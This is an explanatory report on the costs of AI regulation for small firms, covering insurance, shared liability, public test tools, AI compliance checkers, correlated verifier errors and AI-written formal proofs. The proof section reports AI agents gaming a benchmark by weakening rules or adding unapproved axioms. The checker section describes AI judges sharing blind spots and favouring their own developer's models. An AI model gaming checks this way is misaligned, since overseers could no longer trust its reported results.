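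The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's checks. The firm described earlier has €400,000 in assets and a 10% yearly chance of a failure that does €10 million of harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose only €40,000 a year, so it checks nothing. If the law requires it to insure the full €10 million, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the premium for an unchecked tool is €1 million. In the earlier example, checks costing about €150,000 covered 95% of the work. If the insurer can observe those checks, the premium would fall to about €50,000, and the firm would save far more than it spends on them.

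If the insurer cannot observe the checks, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same, so checking saves a firm no money. A richer firm that used to check 95% of its work might then stop checking because the insurer would pay for any failure, and its product would become more dangerous.

Insurers can prevent this by inspecting a firm, refusing to cover it until it meets a safety standard, or making it pay the first part of any loss. But Trout lists past failures by insurers. Some charged too little to win customers, and some encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. An insurer that wants to grow quickly can gain from lax inspections, just as a private regulator can.

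Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm when accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than the firm's customers. It has much less potential for small risks and faulty products, because lost sales already give firms a reason to be careful. For the leading AI developers, he proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, from a single specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. Developers could not then switch to a laxer insurer. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

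Loan software doesn't fit neatly into either of Trout's categories. Wrongly refused applicants are outsiders, so the threat of lost sales does little to protect them, but the harms are small and scattered. Insurers also pay only when someone makes a claim, so the premium doesn't reflect wrongful refusals that nobody challenges, however carefully the insurer inspects the firm.

Inspection has a fixed cost too. A policy that pays up to €1 million, with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, has a yearly premium of around €10,000. An insurer cannot afford a €15,000 inspection for such a policy, so it will probably send a questionnaire instead. It could do better by testing a widely rented model once for all its clients, or by accepting an audit that the firm already has.

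General business insurance may not cover losses from AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A small firm could renew its usual policy without noticing that it had lost this cover.

Insurers also sell specialised policies. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by an AI system performing worse than expected. Trout's employer combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents. Insurers assess the system as part of selling these policies, and premiums can reward safety only if they do. However, a policy against poor performance may compensate a lender for bad loans without compensating the applicants its tool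 wrongly refused.

### When rivals pay the rest

No developer could pay for the worst disasters its AI might cause. Friedman proposes that when a leading developer can't pay for all the harm its AI has caused, its rivals should have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on American guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay a failed insurer's claims.

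Suppose one developer causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Its rivals owe the other $200 billion, and a rival with a 30% share owes $60 billion. If that rival puts the chance of such a disaster at 0.5% a year, its expected loss is $300 million a year. It therefore has a reason to press the other developer for better tests, or to share a safety tool it would otherwise keep to itself. Friedman also expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests exempting such agreements from competition law.

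A developer might take more risks if it knew that others would help pay. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the developer responsible has run out of money. He admits that bankruptcy could itself cause harm, for example if a less careful company bought the developer's technology. Rivals could instead start paying once the costs passed a fixed sum, and the developer would repay them over time.

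Friedman wants riskier developers to owe a larger share, but the measures he suggests are computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These measure how large a developer is, not how careful, so a developer that doubled its testing would owe as much as before. The formula would reward safety only if it included the results of audits or inspections, which somebody would have to pay for.

The rivals' money is limited too, and even a whole industry could be unable to pay for harm on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme needs effective liability law, because rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

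Friedman wrote the proposal for leading developers, and its incentive for firms to watch their rivals almost disappears when there are many of them. Suppose 1,000 loan software firms each have €400,000 in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing €10 million of harm. On average, one firm causes that harm each year and can pay only €400,000, leaving the others to pay €9.6 million, or about €9,600 each. A firm that inspected another and halved that firm's risk would save the group €4,800 a year but would itself save less than €5. With five equally risky developers, the inspecting developer would keep a quarter of the saving.

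The 1,000 firms could instead pay for a common inspector and charge riskier members more. They would then have a mutual insurer, which is one owned by its policyholders. Friedman says many of the largest American law firms insure themselves this way. A shared fund without an inspector would still compensate more victims, but careful firms would pay for careless ones without getting any extra safety.

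Another option is to make the developer of a rented model pay what its customers cannot. The developer has the money, and because it already deals with all of these customers, it could require them to run certain tests before granting access. It could also decide that small customers are not worth the risk, in which case the twelve-person firm would lose its supplier even if its tool were safe.

### Test tools and services paid for by the state

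Private companies have little reason to develop safety tools for everyone. Friedman notes that one firm's use of a tool leaves it just as available to others, and that copying is easy, so the maker struggles to profit. The state can instead use taxpayers' money to pay for the tool once and let every firm use it for free. If a test suite costs €2 million and 1,000 firms use it, taxpayers spend €2,000 per firm.

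The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, released such a tool, Inspect, in 2024. It runs tests on language models and records the results. The twelve-person firm could use it to submit the same loan application a hundred times and count how often the answer changes. Known users include METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that specialise in measuring AI. A firm without such expertise would still have to write its own tests and find past loans to run them on.

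In 2022, Singapore's government introduced AI Verify, a toolkit that combines software tests with a checklist of good practice. Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines and a few start-ups were among the first companies to try it or comment on it. Large companies may find free tools easier to use because they already employ people who can interpret the results.

A public body can avoid this problem by running the tests itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long offered free testing of face recognition software to any developer. Developers never see the test photographs, so they cannot tune their software to them. In 2019, NIST published results for 189 programs from 99 developers, and many made more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. Buyers could compare a start-up's program with a large company's on the same test.

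A similar service for loan software could keep a hidden set of past applications whose outcomes are known. It would help the twelve-person firm more than free software does, because a new supplier has no loan records of its own. Face recognition programs do much the same job everywhere, but a loan tool that works well for salaried workers may fail for seasonal ones, so the service would need records from many kinds of lenders. It still could not show how a particular lender's staff respond to the tool's recommendations.

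Public help also depends on which industries a government chooses to support. The EU and its member states fund testing facilities for AI in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities, but not in finance. A firm that gets public help may still pay most of the cost itself. In the earlier study of one small firm under the AI Act, public support covered only about a quarter of the cost.

A free testing service doesn't help if a firm sees no reason to use it. Face recognition developers submit their software partly because buyers read the results. A free test wouldn't change what the most careless suppliers do unless lenders similarly asked for the results or regulators required them.

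## Can AI do the compliance work itself?

AI can already draft compliance documents, run tests and answer most questions about the law, but it is not yet accurate enough to certify a system without a person checking its work. Automation would lower the cost of compliance, whereas auditors and shared test tools spread that cost over many firms. Paperwork is the easiest work to automate, but it doesn't make a loan tool safer on its own. AI systems that check other AI systems also tend to miss some of the same faults.

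### What AI could take over

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law and AI, 2026) makes a case for automating compliance work. Its two authors say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect progress in AI to make many rules cheaper to follow. They think AI agents will be able to look for weaknesses in other AI systems, run safety tests, monitor for incidents, track changes in the law, turn legal duties into office procedures, train staff, file reports and write to regulators.

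Some work would stay expensive. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre. A rule may require human judgement, for example by having people try to provoke a model into dangerous answers. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, AI cannot shorten the wait.

The European cost estimates give a rough idea of how much AI could save. Documentation and information for users account for €8,017, or 27%, of the €29,277 that Renda and colleagues estimated for the AI Act's five main duties. Human oversight accounts for another 27%, but software cannot take that over because the duty is to let a person watch the system and step in. A firm could save far more on its quality management system, the largest item in CEPS's estimates, because it consists largely of written procedures.

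Lower fixed costs would help small firms most. In the first invented example, four model updates a year raised the cost of each firm's fixed checks to $600,000, or $30 per application for the twelve-person firm and 30 cents for its rival. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the small firm would save $27 per application and the rival 27 cents. For a small firm with $1 million in revenue, the cost of these checks would fall from 60% of revenue to 6%.

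The firm gets these savings only if sellers of compliance tools compete on price. The Institute warns that a few vendors could keep prices high, and suggests regulators could wait to approve such tools until several companies offer them.

### A rule that waits for the technology

The Institute's main proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Its example is an imaginary US law against exporting certain AI models without permission. The law covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that would make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Experts now test models for this danger largely by hand, and a small developer may be unable to afford the tests.

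The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to identify the models the law covers, with an error rate of at most 1% in each direction, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. It would also have to be for sale to every regulated firm on fair terms and produce a summary that people could review. The Institute offers these numbers only as placeholders.

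Thresholds based on computing power or revenue exempt small firms. A trigger would limit the cost for every firm the law covers. It would also create a market for companies that build compliance tools. But a price limit does not make the burden equal. If the twelve-person firm had to buy a $10,000 test after each of four updates, it would pay $2 per application, while its rival would pay 2 cents.

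The Secretary would struggle to establish that a tool met the 1% limit. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 300 dangerous models without missing any. That many dangerous models may not exist, and experts would first have to confirm by hand that each one was dangerous. Even a tool that met the limit would raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, it would also flag about 10 harmless ones, so about half its warnings would be wrong.

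The decision would also be political. A Secretary could keep finding the tools inadequate out of dislike for the law, or approve a poor tool out of support for it. Developers who wanted to avoid the law would benefit if the tools failed, although some of them would be best placed to build one. An independent laboratory with secret test cases, like the American service for face recognition, would be harder to influence, but it would need the same 300 models.

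Until the trigger is met, the law protects nobody. The Institute acknowledges that rules could arrive too late if dangerous capabilities come before the tools. In the earlier loan example, each year that a law waited for checks to become cheaper would save the firm €184,000 and cost the public about €1.95 million in avoidable harm. A trigger based only on price can delay a rule that is worth having even while it is expensive. Such a trigger makes more sense when nobody knows whether a danger is real, because an early rule might then cost a lot and prevent nothing.

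Lawmakers could limit the delay by setting a date on which the rule takes effect even if the trigger hasn't been met. SME United proposed holding back the EU's high-risk duties until standards and guidance were ready, which would have worked much like a trigger without such a date.

### Compliance built into software

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that manual compliance will fail even if money is no obstacle, because AI systems change faster than people can assess them. The twelve-person firm has this problem when its provider replaces the model a month after the firm has tested its tool. The paper proposes that software should check and correct an AI system for as long as it is in use.

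The design has two parts. An "Inspector" compares information about the system with the law. If it finds a violation, it reports the details to a "Mechanic", which tries to fix the problem. For example, the Inspector might report that a training dataset contains too many errors and name the provision this breaks, and the Mechanic would then clean the data. The Inspector checks the system again, and the two repeat the process until the system passes.

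Marino and Lane consider it an especially serious error for the Inspector to pass a system that breaks the law, because the Mechanic then does nothing. To avoid this, the Inspector needs complete, current and trustworthy information. The loan firm could not supply all of it, because it has never seen its provider's training data. As Marino and Lane acknowledge, proving facts about data or a model to someone without access to them remains an open research problem.

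Repeating the process can also let more faulty systems pass. Suppose the Inspector passes 10% of faulty systems and all sound ones at each inspection, and the Mechanic's repairs succeed 60% of the time. Of 100 faulty systems, 10 pass the first inspection and 90 go for repair. Systems whose repairs fail are inspected again, and about 6 more eventually pass with their faults, bringing the total to about 16%.

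Marino and Lane offer a blueprint for software that does compliance work and propose ways to measure how well it works. They base their argument on how fast AI systems change, not on a demonstration that the software can keep up.

### How accurate are the tools?

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can judge compliance with the EU AI Act from documents. They used a model to write 120 extracts from the technical files of fictional high-risk systems, including credit-scoring tools, and steered two-thirds of the extracts towards non-compliance. Three people with legal training rated each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models then rated the extracts on the same scale.

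The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of the extracts and stricter on only 1.7%. Leniency is the more dangerous error, because it leads a firm to leave a violation in place. The researchers made GPT-4o less lenient by asking it for harsh and critical ratings, but it then agreed less well with the experts on every other measure.

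The experts disagreed too. One gave a credit-scoring extract a 1, while the other two gave it a 5. Part of the uncertainty comes from the law, because courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and a better model would not remove it. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a later test, with newer models, in which eight systems answered 110 questions about the AI Act itself. Five of the systems were specialist tools. All three authors work with regenold, the regulatory consultancy that organised the test as a competition. The share of fully correct answers ranged from 63% to 90%. The best specialist tool scored 90.3%, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 with a simple document search scored 89.4%, so buying a specialist tool does not guarantee better answers.

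An accuracy of 90% is useful for a first opinion but poor for a whole compliance file, because a firm that needs ten answers has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right if the errors are independent. Some questions were also too hard for nearly every system. One was about when a supplier may process sensitive personal data to look for bias, which the loan firm would need to know before testing its tool for discrimination. The answers fell short in 36 of 48 gradings because they left out the need to comply with data protection law. Other failures partly reflect strict marking, as when the systems wrote "not necessarily" and the marking scheme required a plain "no".

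The competition used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, and the Digital Omnibus changed that law before the last contestants finished. The scores therefore do not measure how quickly a tool adapts to new rules.

Firms are already using simpler tools. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 that are available to the public, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Only two use AI, and most of the others are questionnaires with fixed rules. Ten of the 12 help a firm work out whether its system is high-risk, but each of the main duties that follow, such as managing risk, controlling data quality and ensuring accuracy, is covered by only four or five. None checked whether the user had described the system completely and consistently. One AI-based checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited when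 the checker ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when the checker ran on GPT-5.

These studies measured accuracy and coverage, not hours saved. Marino and colleagues cite an estimate that assessing one system takes up to two and a half days, so a document-reading tool could save at most that much time at that step. If a lawyer has to verify the tool's findings, the saving would be smaller.

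### When the checker has the same blind spots

Catalini and colleagues write that using AI to check AI is a "tempting shortcut" that "manufactures false confidence", because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

The danger depends on how often the errors coincide. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 10%. In general, the pair misses a share of 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. A firm with 1,000 faults would then have 55 left, but would expect only 10 if it assumed independent errors.

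Adding more checkers may not solve the problem. If every available model misses the same 5% of faults, a hundred checkers will miss them too. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such limits and explains that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors but poor at finding the ones a particular AI system tends to make.

Different models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a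 more accurate model is not necessarily a more independent checker.

A checker that answers each question itself and compares the results passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so a 60% match rate between wrong answers does not mean that it misses 60% of errors. If the checker gets 30% of the questions that the first system got wrong wrong too, and its wrong answers match 60% of the time, it passes 18% of the errors. If its wrong answers matched only at random, it would pass 10%.

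Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. This matters for the competition on the AI Act because Virgolin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade answers, including those from two systems built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A person who reviewed 50 of the grades agreed with all of them. This is reassuring, but a sample of 50 could show no errors even if the judge were wrong 5% of the time.

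Research on newer models supports the same conclusion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how often 38 models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the overlap was 0.167 for the models whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for those whose writing differed most. A firm might therefore roughly halve the overlap above chance by choosing a very different model as its checker, but some would remain.

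The overlap can be much greater in particular fields. When models erred on questions about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Forecasting differs from finding faults, but if two checkers' misses were as strongly correlated, the pair in the example would miss about 8% of faults instead of 1%.

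A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other developer's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the second model's ability may matter more than its independence. Song also excluded some records of doubtful origin. Because the errors were planted, the experiment does not show how well either model finds the mistakes it makes naturally.

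The twelve-person firm could estimate how many faults its checkers miss by having a person review a random sample of the recommendations they pass. If the tool makes 1,000 faulty recommendations among its 20,000, and the checkers miss 55 of them, a sample of 1,000 would contain about three. If the checkers missed only 10, the sample would probably contain one or none. At €3.33 per review, the sample would cost about €3,300, compared with €67,000 for reviewing every application. This method finds only faults that a reviewer can recognise in five minutes, so it would miss many wrongful refusals.

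Another solution is a check that does not rely on a language model's judgement. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a program that approves a robot's plan only if the plan obeys fixed rules and reaches the goal. The robot then never carries out an invalid plan, even if the language model proposes many. Mathematical proof can provide such a check. The loan firm could block any refusal that cites a document the applicant never submitted, but no fixed rule can establish who will repay.

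### Paperwork without safety

A language model could write a convincing risk-management file for a loan tool that nobody has tested, and another model could approve the file. The *AIReg-Bench* experiment measured how well models assess documents, so even a perfect score would not show that models can tell whether a document is true. Marino and colleagues recognise that developers could word their documents to get a favourable assessment.

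Tao and colleagues warn that as professional-looking documents become easier to produce, auditors may find it harder to spot inaccuracies in them. A firm can also leave out facts or keep asking a chatbot until it gets the answer it wants. In one conversation, a checker classified a system as prohibited, then changed the classification to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a firm's objections could just as easily change a correct answer to a wrong one.

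Cheap paperwork can also make it harder for careful firms to stand out. Suppose lenders pay €20,000 a year more to a supplier with a thorough safety file. A careful firm already has its test results and can write the file for €10,000, while a careless firm would have to spend €40,000 to fake one convincingly. Only the careful firm produces one, so lenders can treat the file as evidence of care. If AI cuts both costs to €500, both firms produce a file and lenders stop paying extra for it. They would then need evidence that is harder to fake, such as results on past loans that the supplier has never seen.

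The Institute suggests giving firms legal advantages for using an approved compliance tool properly. Officials might inspect them less often, or courts might presume that they had taken reasonable care. Regulators would first need to be confident that the tool worked in practice, and firms that gave it misleading information would lose these advantages.

Even so, the protection could lead a firm to check less. In the earlier model, a firm that expected to lose €200,000 a year without checks did best by spending about €69,000 on verification. If legal protection reduced that expected loss to €50,000, the firm would do best by spending nothing. The public would be safer only if the approved tool prevented more harm than the checks it replaced.

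### Requirements that grow as costs fall

If compliance becomes cheaper, lawmakers may ask for more of it, which can be sensible, and the stricter rule can still cost less than the old one did. If checks in the loan example became twice as effective per euro, the best budget for society would fall from €184,000 to about €110,000, while the share of work checked would rise from 97.5% to 98.75%.

Officials might demand reports that prevent no harm, because AI makes each one seem to cost almost nothing. Suppose a firm files ten reports a year. Each costs €1,000 to prepare and takes a manager an hour to read and sign, at €40 an hour, for a total of €10,400. AI then cuts the preparation cost to €50 per report, and the regulator asks for 200 reports. Preparation still costs €10,000, but the manager now spends 200 hours on the reports, which adds €8,000. The firm's total rises to €18,000, and the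 manager has less time to look for faults in the product.

US federal agencies must prepare environmental impact statements before major projects, a reporting duty that the Institute says has grown into a great burden. It cites a 2014 US Government Accountability Office report that put the average completion time at 1,675 days and the cost at between $250,000 and $2 million. These figures do not show that cheaper drafting caused the growth, since courts, cautious officials and more complex projects could also have lengthened the statements.

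Some of the benefits the Institute expects from automation would also make it easier to add requirements. Regulators could use AI to draft and compare many more versions of a rule, and firms could meet an amended rule by sending different information through tools they already have. The Institute says a trigger would guarantee that compliance costs always stay below the chosen limit, but this holds only while the requirements stay the same. To protect the twelve-person firm from later additions, the law would have to apply the limit to the total cost of all the requirements each time they are amended.

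## Can mathematical proof become cheap enough for ordinary firms?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. It gives a stronger result than testing because the proof covers every possible input. It is getting cheaper for small pieces of software with clear rules, because AI can now write many of the proofs and a simple program can check them. Proving that a large system meets its specification still costs more than an ordinary firm can pay, and no proof can settle whether a loan tool treats applicants fairly.

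### A payment rule and its proof

Suppose the twelve-person firm adds a feature that pays out approved loans from a lender's account. The specification has one rule: the program never moves more than the balance. Let *b* be the balance, *a* the amount requested and *m* the amount moved, all in whole cents. The rule is

*m* ≤ *b*, for every *a* and for every *b* of at least zero.

The program is a single instruction: if *a* ≤ *b*, move *a*; otherwise, move nothing.

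The proof has two cases. If *a* ≤ *b*, the program moves *a*, so *m* equals *a*, which is no more than *b*. If *a* > *b*, the program moves nothing, so *m* is zero, which is no more than *b* because *b* is at least zero. There are no other cases, so the rule always holds. Testing could not establish this, because balances and requests of up to €1 million, counted in cents, allow about 10¹⁶ combinations, and a computer trying a million per second would need more than 300 years.

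Engineers write such proofs in languages like Lean, which give programs and rules an exact meaning. A small program, the proof checker, then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for a bank's ledger, under which creating an account that does not yet exist gives it a balance of zero.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The payment proof relied on the balance never being negative. In a real system, other parts of the software can also change the balance by charging fees and reversing payments. Someone has to find a statement that stays true through all these operations (an invariant) and prove that each operation preserves it. If a proof has 20 steps and each step offers 10 plausible moves, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences to search, but the checker only follows the 20 steps of the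 finished proof.

A firm can therefore use proofs from an AI system it does not trust. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". If the AI writes a wrong proof, the checker rejects it, and the firm loses only some computing time. If the firm instead asked a second language model for its opinion of the code, that model might miss the same errors as the first.

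The firm still has to check that the AI proved the right statement. An AI system could weaken the rule or add an axiom, which is a statement the checker accepts without proof. In their tests of AI agents, Ye and colleagues guarded against both by copying each agent's work into a fresh version of the project and rejecting unapproved axioms. Their best agent still tried such tricks, and the grader rejected its work as cheating on 14% of the rules it failed to prove.

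### What a proof used to cost

The labor needed for a mathematical proof is best documented for seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of code. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and programming, and that repeating it would take fewer than 10. ARIA's figures are 27 person-years and 9,300 lines.

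People often quote 20 person-years for seL4's proof alone. But according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of one of seL4's developers, that figure includes libraries that other projects can reuse, and only 11 person-years went into seL4 itself. The seL4 team wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand.

An earlier post on the same blog, *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts the cost of designing, programming and proving seL4 at less than $400 per line, excluding one-off tools and libraries. A comparable kernel without a proof had cost a third to half as much. Trustworthy Systems also cites an industry rule of thumb that conventional certification at a high security level costs $1,000 per line, and says this certification gives less assurance than proof. These comparisons come from seL4's developers, who have an interest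 in making proof look affordable.

At $400 per line, a 2,000-line payment component would cost the twelve-person firm $800,000, or 80% of its annual revenue if it earns $1 million a year. Without a proof, the same component would cost about $270,000 to $400,000. If proofs were free, the firm would save at least half the cost, but careful design and programming would still be expensive unless AI made them cheaper too.

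The cost of a proof also rises faster than the size of the system. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Doubling the specification would then quadruple the proof. Splitting a specification of size *S* into *k* independent parts reduces the total from *S*² to

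*k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*,

so ten parts would need a tenth of the work. In practice, the parts interact, and engineers also have to prove that they work together. The seL4 team could not divide its kernel this way because almost everything in it is connected. An ordinary firm often can, by proving only the component that moves money.

Changes to a system require further proof work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes how the seL4 team later proved that the kernel stops one program from learning another's secrets. The work took about 41 person-months, including 18.5 spent changing the specification and repairing earlier proofs. The earlier work also saved effort, because the team could prove the new property for the short specification and carry the result over to the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof for the code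 would have taken at least 20 person-years.

### How well AI writes proofs

AI systems can now write many small programs and prove that they meet their specifications. A 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites tested general-purpose models on 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that finds many proof steps automatically; 44% in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust; and 27% in Lean.

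Specialised systems did better in 2026. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a program and its proof, then uses the checker's error messages to repair them. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in an existing Dafny benchmark. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that AI agents completed up to 96.2% of the tasks in another Lean benchmark, counting only tasks with sound specifications. The Lean benchmarks differ, so the rise from 27% to 96.2% is not a precise measure of progress.

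Most of these tasks involve a single function, whereas a product has many functions that depend on each other. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark of 43 whole software projects, with 2,705 rules in total. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the missing code and prove every rule. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, completed 27 projects. The next best, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even in a version of the test that supplied the code.

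The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual rules. Those it missed tended to depend on the same few invariants, so failing to establish one invariant could leave a whole group of rules unproved. Agents did worst on rules requiring an output to account for every relevant input, and failed to prove 47.1% of them. An example would be a rule that a monthly statement must list every payment. Firms often most want to know whether rules like this hold.

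In five cases, an agent replaced a standard method with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct but less efficient. The new programs gave correct results, and the rules did not cover speed. A firm that asks for a program that is proved correct could therefore get one that is too slow to use.

AI has also produced proofs about widely used software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter, describes how a team at the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. Almost every computer uses zlib to compress files. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

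### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the main attempt to make such proofs practical at scale. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA instead planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted AI to have numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

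Each guarantee would have needed a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof certificate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page on the first funded projects, describes the certificate as an argument, which can be checked efficiently, that a controller meets its specification within the model. For a power grid, the model might describe demand, weather and equipment, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year. The certificate would show that the AI controller stays within this limit, provided the model is accurate.

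ARIA divided the work into three areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. It set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work, but cancelled that area in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought the models would soon develop many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's money. He also thought he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools.

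ARIA also dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems. The gatekeeper was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, but *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's main programme page, says that progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann now wants AI agents to produce proved software rapidly, starting with cybersecurity.

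The original plan would have set limits on what AI systems do. Most of the new work instead uses AI to prove properties of conventional software, such as the programs that control access to a server. This does less to verify AI itself but is more likely to produce something ordinary firms can use soon.

The £20 million call for proposals, published on 20 May 2026, is for components that are fit for real use and have machine-checked proofs of their key security properties. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building a component and proving its properties, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Suggested targets include software for remote access to servers, the systems that run AI models for customers, and proof checkers themselves.

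Each team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months. ARIA expects a team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles. AI therefore replaces part of the old labour cost with a computing bill. The twelve-person firm could not pay for such a project, but it might use the result. If 10,000 firms used a component that cost £3 million, it would cost £300 per firm.

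ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that others can inspect them, but the teams keep ownership of the software and may charge for it. If they take no steps towards selling or deploying it within a year of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require them to release the code.

ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has not yet reported results from these projects and is still accepting applications. In an earlier project on the supply of medicines, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and modelled its processes mathematically, which is groundwork for a guarantee.

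The best evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an American military research programme. Between 2012 and 2017, it built flight-control software backed by mathematical proofs, including for a helicopter with a crew, and expert attackers could not break it. ARIA still has to show that AI can make such work cheap and fast enough for widely used software.

### Writing the right rule

The payment program has a fault that its proof does not reveal. If someone requests a payment of minus €50, the program takes €50 from the recipient. This satisfies the rule that a payment can't exceed the balance, because minus €50 is below any balance. The firm could add a rule that the amount *m* is never negative, but a program that never pays anybody would satisfy both rules. The specification also has to require the program to carry out every valid request.

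*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* describes the same problem with a program that sorts numbers. If the specification requires only an ascending list of the right length, the program can ignore a three-number input and return 0, 1, 2. If every number in the output must also come from the input, the program can still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. Closing each gap makes the proof longer, even when the code stays the same, so a low price for a proof may just mean that the specification was weak.

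Specialists make these mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries in one benchmark, and its makers had accepted all of them. AI can help find some errors. Ye and colleagues let AI agents prove that no program could satisfy a rule, or that the supplied code broke one, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But this method cannot detect a rule that is too weak, like the one in the payment example, because programs can satisfy it.

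Ordinary tests are therefore still useful. A tester who tried a negative payment would find the fault in seconds. Breen and colleagues found that proof checks and tests measure different aspects of a program.

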